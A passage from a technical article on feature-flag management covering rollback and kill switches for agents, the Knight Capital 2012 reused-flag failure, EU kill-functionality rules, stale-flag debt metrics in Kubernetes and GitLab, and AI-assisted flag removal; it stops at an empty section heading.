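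The AI company Anthropic documents similar gaps in its hosted service for running agents, where each change to an agent's settings creates a numbered version. In *Prompt Versioning and Rollback*, a tutorial for the service, Nowicki (2026) adds a rule to the prompt of an agent that sorts support tickets. The number of billing tickets it sends to the right team falls from four out of five to two out of five. Nowicki reverses the change by starting new sessions with version 1, which needs no deployment. Sessions already running are unaffected because they keep the version they started with, according to *Managed Agents*, a guide to the same service. Tickets that version 2 had already sent to the wrong team would also stay there until someone moved them.

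Anthropic's *Define your agent* explains that archiving an agent prevents new sessions but also lets existing ones continue. A coordinator, an agent that delegates to others, keeps using the version of each child agent that was current when someone last updated the coordinator. If an engineer fixes a child's prompt but doesn't update the coordinator, the coordinator will keep starting the faulty version.

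It can be hard to tell whether work has stopped. A session marked idle may still have a workflow open, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. In Claude Code, the company's coding tool, a background task keeps running after the user closes the screen that lists such tasks, according to Anthropic's documentation.

Teams often deliberately let agents finish work they started before a change. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's multi-agent system overview a must read for CIOs* reports that Anthropic avoids updating all its running agents at once to avoid disrupting them. This makes sense when the change is an improved prompt, but an agent that is sending out money needs to stop immediately. A team that keeps each session on the version it started with therefore also needs a kill switch that running sessions check.

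Gupta illustrates such a switch with a simulated runaway agent. An alert arrives after 15 seconds, an operator flips the switch at 22, and every process has stopped by 26. In the incident that inspired the simulation, by his account, a group of agents looped for eleven days in November 2025 and cost $47,000 before a billing alert exposed them. At an even rate that is about $178 an hour, so a faster switch alone would have saved almost nothing.

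Stopping an agent between two steps can leave records incomplete. If the shop's agent issues a refund with one tool call and marks the order as refunded with the next, and someone flips the kill switch between them, the order won't show the refund and an employee may later pay it again. The shop can reduce this risk by having one tool do both steps, recording the refund as pending before it contacts the payment company and as complete afterwards. Employees can then check each pending refund with the payment company before paying anything.

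## How did a reused flag contribute to Knight Capital's loss in 2012?

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its engineers reused an old flag to turn on new code and a technician failed to install that code on one of eight servers. On that server, the flag started an abandoned trading function that bought and sold shares without stopping. Engineers then restored the previous version of the program on the other seven servers, so the flag started the same function there too.

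Knight repurposed an existing flag instead of creating a new one, and this was one of several causes of the loss. Most of the public evidence comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### A function that nobody had used since 2003

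Knight handled about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders, which the SEC calls "parent" orders, into smaller "child" orders and sent them to stock exchanges and other trading venues.

Power Peg was a function inside SMARS. It counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where a flag could still start it. In 2005 engineers moved the counting step to an earlier point in SMARS so that another application could use it, and did not test Power Peg again. After that change, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even after filling the parent order, but the fault went unnoticed because Power Peg was not in use.

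In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme meant to get small investors better prices, which was due to start on 1 August. Knight's engineers wrote new code for the program's orders, intending it to replace the Power Peg code, and reused Power Peg's flag. Once the old code was gone, a flag value of "yes" would select the new code instead.

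This flag was a marker carried on each order, which SMARS read when the order arrived from another part of Knight's trading platform. Unlike in a modern flag service, there was no central switch for an operator to turn off. To disable the flag, an operator would have had to stop other programs from marking orders or make SMARS reject marked orders.

The SEC did not explain why the engineers reused the flag. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, the message format had a fixed number of bits for flags and Knight had used them all, so an engineer reused a bit from a function that was no longer in use. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The account draws on public sources and on people who worked at Knight, and its author calls it second- or third-hand. It differs from the SEC's findings on some details, giving ten servers instead of eight and a loss of $440 million.

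### One flag, two meanings

Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician did not copy it to the eighth server. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On 1 August, what happened to an order therefore depended on which server received it:

| Code on the server | Flag "no" | Flag "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| New code (seven servers) | Ordinary handling | Retail Liquidity Program |
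| Old code (eighth server) | Ordinary handling | Power Peg, with no working stop |

Before August, the old code did no harm because no orders carried the flag. Knight's plan was safe only if every server had the new code before the first flagged order arrived.

The first signs of trouble came at 8:01 a.m., when one of Knight's systems began responding to some of the new program's orders, which were meant for early trading, with automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them to find the fault afterwards.

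When trading began at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' parent orders were already filled, but this information never reached SMARS. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million completed trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

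By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in the other 74. Its trading also distorted the prices that other investors paid or received. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of all trading.

Stopping SMARS could not reverse the completed trades, and Knight lost $460 million on the resulting positions. The loss nearly bankrupted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Within a year, Knight's parent company merged with a rival, GETCO.

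### Why going back made things worse

While SMARS was still connected to the market, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began sending marked orders to Power Peg too. If the servers shared the work evenly, the proportion of marked orders reaching Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them. The SEC did not publish when the engineers removed the code or how much of the loss came afterward.

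Rolling back to the old code was reasonable. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, John Allspaw, formerly of Flickr, asks whether anyone would be surprised to see engineers return to the last working version after a deployment went wrong. The previous version of SMARS had worked the week before, when no orders carried the flag, but Knight restored it while orders were still arriving with the flag set.

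The table above suggests that it is safer to stop marking orders before changing the code. Both versions of the code treat an unmarked order the same way, so a team could then change the code on any server without risk from the flag. Customers in the new program would have missed its better prices for a day. Turning a feature on takes the opposite sequence, as in Amazon's two-step deployments, where the code is on every server before any order is marked.

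Turning off the flag might not have been enough. An order already inside Power Peg had passed the point where SMARS read the flag, and the count that should have ended it no longer worked. Disconnecting SMARS from the market would have stopped the damage immediately and given the engineers time to deal with the flag and then the code.

Teams with modern flag services can make the same mistake. Suppose the shop's new checkout malfunctions and an engineer redeploys last week's version while the flag is still on. A flag with a new name won't affect that version, but one with a reused name may turn on whatever the name used to control.

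### Nobody had a rule for disconnecting

Knight had no procedure for an incident like this. In the SEC's view, Knight's technical staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, they searched for the fault while the system kept sending orders.

The unwanted shares collected in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they were coming from. *The Knight Capital Disaster* reports that staff first suspected new trading algorithms, and engineers shut those off. It also reports that someone flipped a kill switch at 10:15, which ended Knight's trading for the day. If that is right, Knight already had a way to stop trading but lacked a rule for when to use it.

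Knight could have greatly reduced its loss with a rule to disconnect the router whenever nobody could explain a fast-growing position within five minutes. Its unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $148 million a minute. At that rate, they would have totaled about $740 million after five minutes, and probably less, because the failed rollback increased the rate later on. Disconnecting would have forced customers to wait or go elsewhere, and SMARS handled at least 1% of US share trading. That disruption was small compared with the loss, but the staff on duty had to weigh it without knowing how large the loss would be.

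### Weighing the causes

Two lists of what went wrong at Knight leave out the reuse of the flag. In the press release announcing the settlement, the SEC (2013) named two "critical technology missteps": the 2005 change that broke Power Peg's count and the incorrect deployment in July 2012. A finance professor's blog post, *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* (jrvarma.in), lists three failures. It treats the decision to leave unused code in place as the first in the chain, the lack of testing in 2005 as the worst, and the missed server as perhaps the least serious.

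The reused flag and the missed server both contributed to the loss. If Knight had used a new flag, the old code on the eighth server would not have started Power Peg in response to it. The server would probably have handled the marked orders in the ordinary way or rejected them, and some customers would have missed the new program's prices. Going back to the old code would have been safe for the same reason. With the reused flag, even if the technician had updated all eight servers correctly, restoring the old version because of an unrelated bug would have made every server start sending marked orders to Power Peg.

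Dead code was as necessary to the accident as the reused flag, since a flag cannot start a deleted function. The professor would require tests for any code left in a system, even if nobody uses it. That rule may not hold in practice. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, Power Peg did have tests, but they began to fail during the 2005 change, and engineers deleted them because the function was obsolete. Deleting the function as well would have been better, although the same account describes its code as deeply entangled with the rest of SMARS.

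The incomplete deployment triggered the accident, but any company that installs software by hand on eight servers will eventually miss one. The deeper problem was a design that could lose hundreds of millions of dollars when that happened.

The missing limits on SMARS's output explain the size of the loss better than any of these. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but at that stage there were only 212 and nothing was wrong with them. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. SMARS had a price cap, but it did not apply to orders like these, which arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

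The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in about a second if the shares had accumulated at an even rate. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool depended on people watching a screen, sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups used one to shut down certain strategies when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

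jrvarma.in disputes the SEC's criticism here. Code that receives its input only from other code in the same system does not normally repeat checks that the other code has made, just as a program does not ask for a user's password in every routine. This is a fair point about input. It does not fit SMARS, which created the child orders itself and was the last program to handle them before they reached the market. No earlier check could have seen them.

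Reusing the flag made the missed server dangerous and caused the rollback to fail. With a working limit on outgoing orders, the same mistakes might have cost Knight only a few million dollars.

### Allspaw's objection to the SEC order

The SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with its rules. Allspaw argues on Kitchen Soap that the resulting order is not a post-mortem, though engineers often read it as one. A team writes a post-mortem after an incident to explain what happened and prevent a recurrence. Like Hochstein on the Google outage, Allspaw wants an explanation to show why each decision made sense at the time, which would require interviewing the people who made it.

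His main complaint is about counterfactuals, statements about what people could or should have done, because they describe events that did not happen. For example, the SEC noted that a second technician could have spotted the missed server. It did not report why the first technician was confident that the installation was complete, or which signs led the team to remove the new code.

Allspaw also suspects that the size of the loss affects how people judge Knight's precautions. He asks whether readers would think them equally poor if Knight had lost $1,000. The SEC's rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed", and he thinks regulators decide what was reasonable by looking at the outcome, which would mean Knight's controls were adequate until the day before the accident.

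The 97 e-mails, which arrived at about one a minute, are a good test of his argument. In hindsight, the words "Power Peg disabled" point to the fault. But the SEC did not report how many other automatic messages the same people received or how often those mattered, so it is unclear whether the e-mails stood out that morning. Allspaw asks whether the passage would read differently if there had been one e-mail, or 10,000.

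*The Knight Capital Disaster* offers answers to some of his questions, with the same caution about its sources. It describes a deployment script that skipped any server it could not connect to and still reported success. One server was down for maintenance that day. Knight then ran the new code for three days without errors and tried it with real orders on one server, which happened to have the update. If this is accurate, the technician's confidence is easy to understand, and the SEC's suggested double-check might have failed too, because a colleague reading the script's report would have seen the same false success. Only checking which version each server was running would have revealed the gap.

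Two readers challenge Allspaw's post in the comments. Richard Cook, whose work on complex systems Allspaw cites, writes that experiments show hindsight bias persists even after people are warned about it, so no one can write an unbiased post-mortem. Another commenter, JC, argues that hindsight has little to do with the matter, because nearly two years before the accident the SEC had already required limits at the point where orders reach the market. Allspaw replied that the rule lets firms decide which limits are appropriate, and that ten trading firms would give ten different answers.

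JC has the stronger case on limits. Firms may disagree about whether a router should stop after $2 million or $50 million of unexplained positions, but any limit in that range would have stopped Knight's router long before its positions reached $6 billion. Allspaw's criticism doesn't undermine the account of the mechanism, which depends on what the code did with a marked order, not on what anyone should have foreseen. The SEC's claims about the e-mails and the second technician are weaker because they identify points where someone could have caught the accident but don't show that a normal team on a normal morning would have.

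### Keeping old flag names out of use

Never reusing a flag's name is the surest protection against Knight's problem. Protocol Buffers, a widely used format for messages between programs, has a similar rule for the numbers that identify each field. Its *Proto Best Practices* tells developers not to reuse a number even if they think nobody uses the field, because old code on another server may break. It also warns that the programs at the two ends of a connection never update at exactly the same time and that one of them may be rolled back, both of which happened at Knight.

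In Protocol Buffers, developers are supposed to reserve the number of a deleted field so that no one can assign it again. The *Language Guide (proto 3)* explains that the format cannot detect when the sender used one definition of a field and the receiver another. Knight's eighth server could not detect the mismatch either, because a marked order looked like a valid request for Power Peg.

Flag services offer similar protection to varying degrees. According to LaunchDarkly's *Archiving old flags*, archiving a flag keeps its name blocked but deleting it frees the name, so the company advises against deletion. An engineer who tries to create a flag with an archived flag's name gets an error message, according to LaunchDarkly's support pages. CloudBees customers cannot reuse a deleted flag's name without help from support staff, according to the company's *Deleting feature flags*. Unleash recommends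 a global list of flag names across all of a company's applications, because reusing an old name can expose an old feature.

These checks apply when someone creates a flag, so they do not stop anyone from attaching new code to an existing one, which is closer to what Knight did. Only code review will catch that. A coding agent that looks through a project for a suitable flag could easily reuse an old one, so a team should instruct it to create a new flag name for every feature and check that it has.

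Old code can also remain on customers' devices, where a company cannot delete it. ConfigCat, another flag company, points out that customers do not always update their mobile apps, so old versions may keep checking a flag that the current code no longer uses. Suppose the shop once used a flag called `spring-offer` to take 30% off every order, and later removed it from the app. If someone reuses the name for a banner, turning on the banner for customers with the new app will also give 30% off to anyone who still has the old one.

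If Knight really had run out of bits, avoiding reuse would have meant adding space to the message format and updating every program that read it. Knight could have reduced the risk of reuse by deleting Power Peg in one deployment, confirming the deletion on every server, and giving the flag its new meaning only in a later version. Rolling back one version would then have restored code that ignored the flag. Rolling back two would still have restored Power Peg, so Knight would also have had to withdraw that older version from use.

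### Kill switches in trading rules

The SEC brought its case under the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset limits. It adopted the rule in November 2010, and firms had to comply with most of it from July 2011, a year before the accident. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalized under the rule, and paid $12 million. One objection, from jrvarma.in, is that the two worst failures came before the rule existed. That is true of the dead code and the untested change, but not of the missing limits.

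Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. Otherwise, a firm could cancel a faulty program's orders only by cancelling all of its orders.

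ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a firm to use a combination of procedures and switches across several systems instead of a single button, provided that one decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any chosen part of them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) similarly requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in certain situations, including when erroneous duplicates appear.

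Canceling orders under Article 12 would have done little for Knight by itself, because its losses came from orders that had already been executed, and a router that is still running can replace canceled orders as fast as the firm withdraws them. Articles 14 and 16 of the European Commission's regulation are more relevant to the case. Article 14 requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down a trading system without disrupting the market, and to test their continuity arrangements every year. Article 16 requires monitoring systems to raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it.

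Article 15 goes furthest because it requires the system to disable itself, without a human decision, after a set number of repeated executions of a trading strategy. The system must then stay disabled until a designated employee turns it back on. Even a high limit of this kind could have stopped SMARS within seconds.

These rules don't cover a router that only chooses where to send an order, because that does not count as algorithmic trading. SMARS also split large orders into smaller ones, and ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists this among the activities that do count when a firm automates them. The briefing, which ESMA calls non-binding, also recommends that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing the logic of its kill switch.

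## Why do old flags pile up, and what do they cost?

Old flags pile up because adding a flag makes the next release safer, while removing it later takes work that users and managers rarely notice. Flag debt is the extra work and risk that accumulate from these stale flags and the code they guard. Power Peg, which Knight left on its servers for nine years, shows how large the risk can be, but most flag debt does smaller, slower harm by making code harder to read, test and change.

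### Why teams add flags and don't remove them

In its engineering handbook, GitLab argues for feature flags with an example in invented units of work. Building a feature takes 10 units, and putting it behind a flag takes 1 more. If the feature causes an outage, reversing it takes 10 units without a flag but only 2 with one. The worst case is therefore 20 units without a flag and 13 with one, and GitLab prefers to plan for the worst case.

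A team could also compare the average cost, which is 10 + 10*p* without a flag and 11 + 2*p* with one, where *p* is the chance that the feature fails. The flag is then worth adding when *p* is above 12.5%. GitLab's calculation leaves out the work of removing the flag after a successful release. If removal adds 1 to the cost, the threshold rises to about 22%. An engineer who never removes the flag leaves that work to whoever works on the code next.

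Removing a flag usually takes more than deleting one `if`. *The Hidden Cost of Feature Flags* (Nadel, 2026) lists the steps: agreeing on a deadline with other teams, deleting the outdated branch, deleting code that only that branch used, repeating until no unused code is left, and removing the flag from the flag service. Engineers often have to do this for colleagues who didn't. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that DoorDash had 1,659 stale flags in May 2026 and estimated that removing each by hand would take one to two hours.

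Removing a flag can also break a working feature. Some programs outside GitLab's main code, such as extensions for code editors, check with GitLab's servers whether a flag is on. If GitLab deletes the flag, an extension that a customer has not updated may treat the flag as off and hide a feature that everyone else now has. GitLab's developer documentation says the result can range from a minor display problem to an incident that affects customers.

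Surveys suggest that clean-up gets the least attention of any part of flag work. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues asked 20 practitioners about 17 practices. On average, 39% used each clean-up practice, compared with 63% for managing flags and 72% for setting them up. Nine of the 20 put a removal task on the team's to-do list, but such tasks are easy to postpone. In a talk the researchers quote, Hodgson describes clients whose removal task stayed at the top of the next work period's list for about six months.

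### Old flags that should stay

An old flag is technical debt only if nobody has a reason to change its value again. The shop's checkout flag becomes stale once every customer has the new checkout and the team no longer plans to go back to the old one. A switch that turns off product recommendations under heavy load can still be useful after ten years.

GitLab gives such operational flags an unlimited lifespan but requires a review every 12 months to confirm that each is still needed. Each flag must also have written instructions on when to use it. The developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, are stricter. According to *Chromium Flag Ownership*, by ellyjones and avi, a flag will probably get permission never to expire only if its developers regularly ask people to change it for debugging or support, have done so for at least six months and don't plan to stop soon.

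A release flag that a team keeps at 100% "just in case" works as a kill switch only if someone maintains and tests the old path. A team that wants this should reclassify the flag as permanent and keep maintaining and testing both checkouts. Otherwise, nobody should flip the flag, and the team should remove it.

### Flags added and removed in Kubernetes and GitLab

The best data on how flags accumulate come from Tërnava, who reconstructed the history of flags in Kubernetes and GitLab from their public code. Kubernetes defines most of its flags in one file, while GitLab defines each flag in its own file. Tërnava used scripts to log every flag definition added or removed in the recorded changes up to August 2025, then checked ten randomly chosen flags from each project by hand.

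| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| First flag in the data | January 2017 | July 2020 |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Flags still in the code | 155 | 403 |
| Average life of removed flags | 472 days | 166 days |
| Median survival of all flags | 734 days | 185 days |
| Flags older than any removed one | 8 | 25 |

Additions exceeded removals by about 35% in Kubernetes and 13% in GitLab.

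The average life of removed flags is misleading because it ignores the ones still in the code, which include the oldest. Tërnava therefore used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. At each removal, the method multiplies the estimated share of survivors by the fraction of flags of that age that remain:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − removed / still present) over all removal ages up to *t*

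Suppose the shop has ten flags and removes one at 30 days, which leaves 90% in place. Two others are only 60 days old, so they drop out of the calculation at that age without counting as removed. If the shop removes one of the remaining seven at 90 days, the share still in place becomes 0.9 × 6/7, or 77%. The median survival is the age at which this share reaches 50%.

Eight flags in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab had lasted longer than any flag that developers ever removed. One of them, `HPAScaleToZero`, lets Kubernetes shut down every copy of an idle program and had stayed at the experimental stage for 2,353 days. These outliers make up about 1% of all flags ever added, but 5% of those still in Kubernetes and 6% of those still in GitLab.

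Tërnava argues that a flag is considerably less likely to be removed once it passes this age. The data can't show that, because by definition nobody has removed an older flag, and few flags are old enough to test the claim. All 25 GitLab outliers date from 2020, when GitLab was moving its existing flags into definition files, so they may reflect that move more than how flags age.

### Three measures of flag debt

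Tërnava proposes five measures that any team can calculate from its own code history. Three of them describe debt most directly:

net accumulation = (flags added − flags removed) / months

cleanup ratio = flags removed / flags added

density = flags in the code / thousands of lines of code

Kubernetes has 103 months of data and 9.98 million lines of code, so its results are

net accumulation = (603 − 448) / 103 = 1.5 a month

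cleanup ratio = 448 / 603 = 0.74

density = 155 / 9,980 = 0.016 per thousand lines

GitLab's figures are 6.5 a month, 0.88 and 0.08. Tërnava calls net accumulation below 2 flags a month sustainable and 5 or more critical, and calls a cleanup ratio of at least 0.85 healthy and one below 0.70 critical. By these thresholds, Kubernetes has sustainable accumulation but a cleanup ratio in the warning zone between 0.70 and 0.85, while GitLab has critical accumulation despite a healthy cleanup ratio. Tërnava attributes the difference to scale, since GitLab adds almost ten times as many flags as Kubernetes and so accumulates many even when it leaves only a small share unremoved.

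### Problems with the thresholds

Tërnava based the thresholds on Kubernetes and GitLab, then used them to rate the same two projects. Kubernetes counts as sustainable at 1.5 a month because Tërnava set the limit just above that, at 2. The thresholds are starting points, as Tërnava says, and Tërnava invites other projects to contribute data.

The ratings also improve as a project gets older, even if the team's habits stay the same. Suppose the shop adds ten flags a month and removes each one after exactly a year. After two years it has added 240 and removed 120, so its cleanup ratio is 0.5 and its net accumulation is 5 a month, both rated critical. After ten years it has added 1,200 and removed 1,080, so the ratio is 0.9 and net accumulation is 1 a month, both rated in the best zone, although the shop has had 120 flags since the end of the first year. A team would learn more by calculating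 the measures for the past 12 months only.

Reorganizing code also inflates the counts. When Kubernetes developers changed how they write gate definitions in 2019, 65 existing gates registered as removed and added again. Sorting the list alphabetically in April 2022 produced 112 additions and 123 removals in a day, though a few of the removals were real, and another sort in 2025 affected 34 gates. If the totals include all of these, about 211 additions and 211 removals never happened. Without them, Kubernetes added 392 gates and removed 237, and its cleanup ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.60, which is critical. Net accumulation stays at 1.5 because the false additions and removals cancel out.

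Tërnava's critical rating of GitLab for flag accumulation has a similar weakness. In late 2020, GitLab merged 222 existing flags into its main code as part of the move to definition files, and it had 335 by the end of that year. The total grew by only about 1.2 flags a month after that, reaching 403 in August 2025, which is slower growth than in Kubernetes. The problem Tërnava rates as critical was mostly over within six months.

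The GitLab count also includes operational flags, which GitLab allows to stay indefinitely, so some of the 403 aren't debt.

### Why Kubernetes keeps its gates for two years

Kubernetes gates last a long time largely because of policy. A gate normally passes through an experimental stage, when it is off by default, and a beta stage, when it is on by default. Once the feature is stable, developers lock the gate so operators can no longer turn the feature off. Kubernetes' deprecation policy then requires the gate to remain for at least two more releases or six months, whichever is longer, to give users time to remove it from their settings.

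In 2024 Kubernetes extended the wait to three releases. *Update feature gate documentation for compatibility version* (Jefftree, 2024) explains that operators can now configure a newer version of Kubernetes to behave like any of the previous three, so the old code has to be there. In its example, a gate introduced in version 1.30 moves through the stages as fast as possible and can be removed only in 1.35. At about four months per release, that takes roughly 600 days, compared with about 490 under the earlier rule. The median of 734 days is therefore not far above the minimum, and the delay gives operators longer to go back.

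Tërnava finds that flags last about six releases in both Kubernetes and GitLab, which releases monthly. The paper describes Kubernetes releases as roughly quarterly, but its figure of 6.1 release cycles implies that each cycle lasts 120 days. If the releases were quarterly, Kubernetes flags would last about 8 releases.

### Dormant code and harder reading

Anyone who can change a stale flag's value can turn the old code back on, even if that code no longer works. An engineer who turns the flag off during an incident to bring back the old checkout could make the incident worse.

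Locking reduces this risk before anyone deletes code. If an operator tries to disable a locked gate, Kubernetes rejects the setting with an error instead of silently running an unsupported combination. Teams with a flag service could get much of the same protection by removing permission to change a flag as soon as they decide not to reverse the change it controls.

Stale flags also make code harder to understand because the value that decides which branch runs is somewhere else:

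```js
if (useNewCheckout) {
  return useGiftCards ? splitPayment(order) : cardPayment(order);
}
return standardCheckout(order);
```

The code has three possible outcomes. If both flags have been at 100% for a year, only `splitPayment` runs, but a reader can't tell that from these lines. A person or a coding agent asked to fix a tax error has to look up both flags or repair all three paths. The usual measure of this burden is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a piece of code and rises by one with each on/off check.

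### How many combinations matter

The number of combinations doubles with each on/off flag, so while ten flags allow 1,024, GitLab's 403 allow a number with 122 digits.

Very few of those combinations ever occur. If all ten of the shop's flags are stale and stay at 100%, its customers experience only one. One mistaken flip could move them to any of ten others, so eleven test runs would cover the current state and every state one flip away. Rollouts are harder to cover because, if all ten flags are at 50%, the calculation that assigns customers to groups will spread them across all 1,024 combinations, given enough customers.

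A fault that appears only when two flags have particular values is still easy to catch, because six test runs can cover every combination of values for any two of the shop's ten flags. The shop can run its tests once with all the flags off, then five more times with each flag on in three of the five runs. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of five, so each flag can have a different set. Any two flags are then both on in at least one run, because three plus three is more than five. Each is also on without the other in at least one run, because their sets differ. The six runs can miss a fault that depends on three flags.

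Hodgson's view that most flags don't affect one another is a practitioner's judgment, and good measurements are hard to find. Tërnava lists earlier research on dependencies between flags, including a study of Microsoft Office, but doesn't say how many combinations cause faults. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues found no testing practices to include in their list of 17 practices and recommend a separate study. Until better evidence exists, a team should generally test pairs of flags, and test larger combinations where several flags affect the same code, as in the checkout example above.

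Each flag also adds testing work. GitLab requires code to work with a flag both on and off for as long as the flag exists, and strongly advises developers to write automated tests for both states. Its test system turns all flags on by default, so a developer has to write a test specifically for the off state.

### Expiry dates

The simplest remedy is to decide when a flag should be removed before creating it. GitLab sets the limit by type: two months for flags that make a deployment less risky, four for unfinished work, and six for beta features and experiments. About half of the flags in Tërnava's data lasted longer than six months, but the data include operational flags and many older flags of a type that GitLab has since replaced, so this doesn't prove that GitLab's developers ignore the limits.

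*Chromium Flag Expiry*, by ellyjones and avi, describes how Chromium retires the experimental settings that users can change in the browser. Each flag is marked with the last version in which it works normally. If the current version is 150, flags marked 150 or later still work. Flags marked 148 or 149 have expired, but a user can bring them back temporarily with another setting. Flags marked 147 or earlier have expired for good. The two-version delay lets people who still depend on a flag notice that it has expired while they can easily restore it. Expiry disables the setting, but a developer still has to delete the flag from the code.

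Expiry dates are easy to postpone. The same developers tell colleagues to leave plenty of slack and say it doesn't matter much whether a flag is removed after one version or five. That is reasonable for browser experiments, but too relaxed for a flag that can bring back an old payment system.

### Builds that fail when a flag expires

Some teams enforce expiry dates automatically. DZone describes a check that warns a team a week before a flag expires, then fails the build if the flag is still there or has no owner. Willison (2023) quotes a developer who worked at The Guardian, where the build system stopped processing a team's jobs once its experiments had expired. The developer admits this seems harsh but found that in many organizations nothing else worked.

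Hodgson calls these mechanisms "time bombs" and, in the talk that Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues quote, says he wouldn't recommend them. Only one of the 20 survey respondents used them. The main danger is that an expired flag can block an urgent, unrelated repair, so the check should let emergency fixes through. Hodgson also mentions programs that won't start if they contain an expired flag. This is a bad idea in production, because servers often restart during an incident and one forgotten date could keep all of them from starting.

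Chromium uses a milder test. *Adding a new feature flag in chrome://flags* tells developers to run a test that requires expiry details for every new flag. Developers must choose a date, but the test never fails just because time has passed.

### Owners and limits on numbers

A reminder is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. ellyjones and avi recommend listing both the one or two engineers who know a flag best and their team's mailing list, so that nobody misses the notice. GitLab requires each flag definition to name the group that owns the flag. A team should also own any flag that a coding agent adds, because nobody will read a reminder sent to an agent whose task ended months ago.

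The remaining remedy is to limit the number of flags, usually by requiring developers to remove one for each one they add. Half of the survey respondents limited their flags in some way, and this was Hodgson's favorite method. A limit stops the number of flags from growing but doesn't reduce an existing backlog. It also encourages developers to delete whichever flag is easiest to remove, or to put two features behind one flag so that neither can be switched off separately. Worse, it tempts them to reuse old flags. According to one account of Knight's accident, the company's engineers reused a flag because they had run out of space for new ones. A limit should therefore exclude kill switches and come with a ban on reuse.

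GitLab also lets developers write the code to remove a flag when they add it, while they still remember the details. They save a patch file that deletes the flag and makes the new behavior permanent, and a program applies it later. However, the patch is useful only if the feature succeeds, and it may not apply if other people change the same lines in the meantime.

No comparison shows which remedy removes the most flags. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues measured how many companies use each practice but not how well it works, and they avoid calling any of them best practices for lack of evidence. Combining a team owner, an early warning and a build check with an emergency exemption would be sensible, because each covers a weakness in the others.

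### Whether agents make the problem worse

No one appears to have published a measurement of whether code written by agents changes how often teams create or abandon flags. Tërnava expects AI-assisted development to increase the number of flags by speeding up feature delivery, but leaves the question to future work. The data end in August 2025 and do not separate agents' changes from people's. GitLab would be a good place to study this because each flag's definition links to the change that introduced it. Researchers could sort those changes by whether an agent wrote them and compare how long the flags stay in the code.

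The likely effect of faster creation is easy to estimate. If the total is roughly steady,

flags in the code = flags added per month × average months each one stays

GitLab had an average of 394 flags in its code and added about 55.5 a month, so each flag stayed for about seven months on average. If agents doubled the rate of additions and flags stayed just as long, GitLab would eventually have almost 790. To keep the total at 394, its engineers would have to remove twice as many flags every month, each after about three and a half months.

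## Can AI agents remove old flags safely?

AI agents can do most of the work of removing an old flag, but a person still needs to confirm which behavior to keep and check the agent's changes to the tests. In the most detailed study of such agents, engineers at the food-delivery company DoorDash accepted 45 of 50 removals and noticed no new faults, but 50 removals are too few to rule out occasional faults. Even a correct removal can cause problems if someone deletes the flag's record while running programs still use it.

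### Removing the checkout flag

Suppose every customer has had the shop's new checkout for three months and the team no longer plans to go back to the old one. An agent asked to remove the `new-checkout` flag must first find every reference to it. These include the code that checks the flag, any constant or function that stands in for its name, the tests, and other programs that read the same flag.

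Next, it needs the target value, which is the value that becomes permanent in the code. For this flag it is `true`, so the agent keeps the new branch and deletes the old one:

```diff
- const useNew = await flags.getBooleanValue(
-   "new-checkout", false, { userId: user.id });
- if (useNew) {
-   return newCheckout(order);
- } else {
-   return standardCheckout(order);
- }
+ return newCheckout(order);
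```

This usually leaves more to delete. If nothing else calls `standardCheckout`, that function can go, followed by any helper functions that only it used.

Cleaning up the tests takes more judgment. A test that turns the flag off and expects the old checkout no longer has a purpose. A test that turns the flag on is still useful, and only the line that sets the flag has to be removed. Some tests cover both checkouts or several flags at once, and the agent has to rewrite those. The team should archive the flag's record in the flag service only after the cleaned-up code is running everywhere.

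### How a tool can keep the wrong branch

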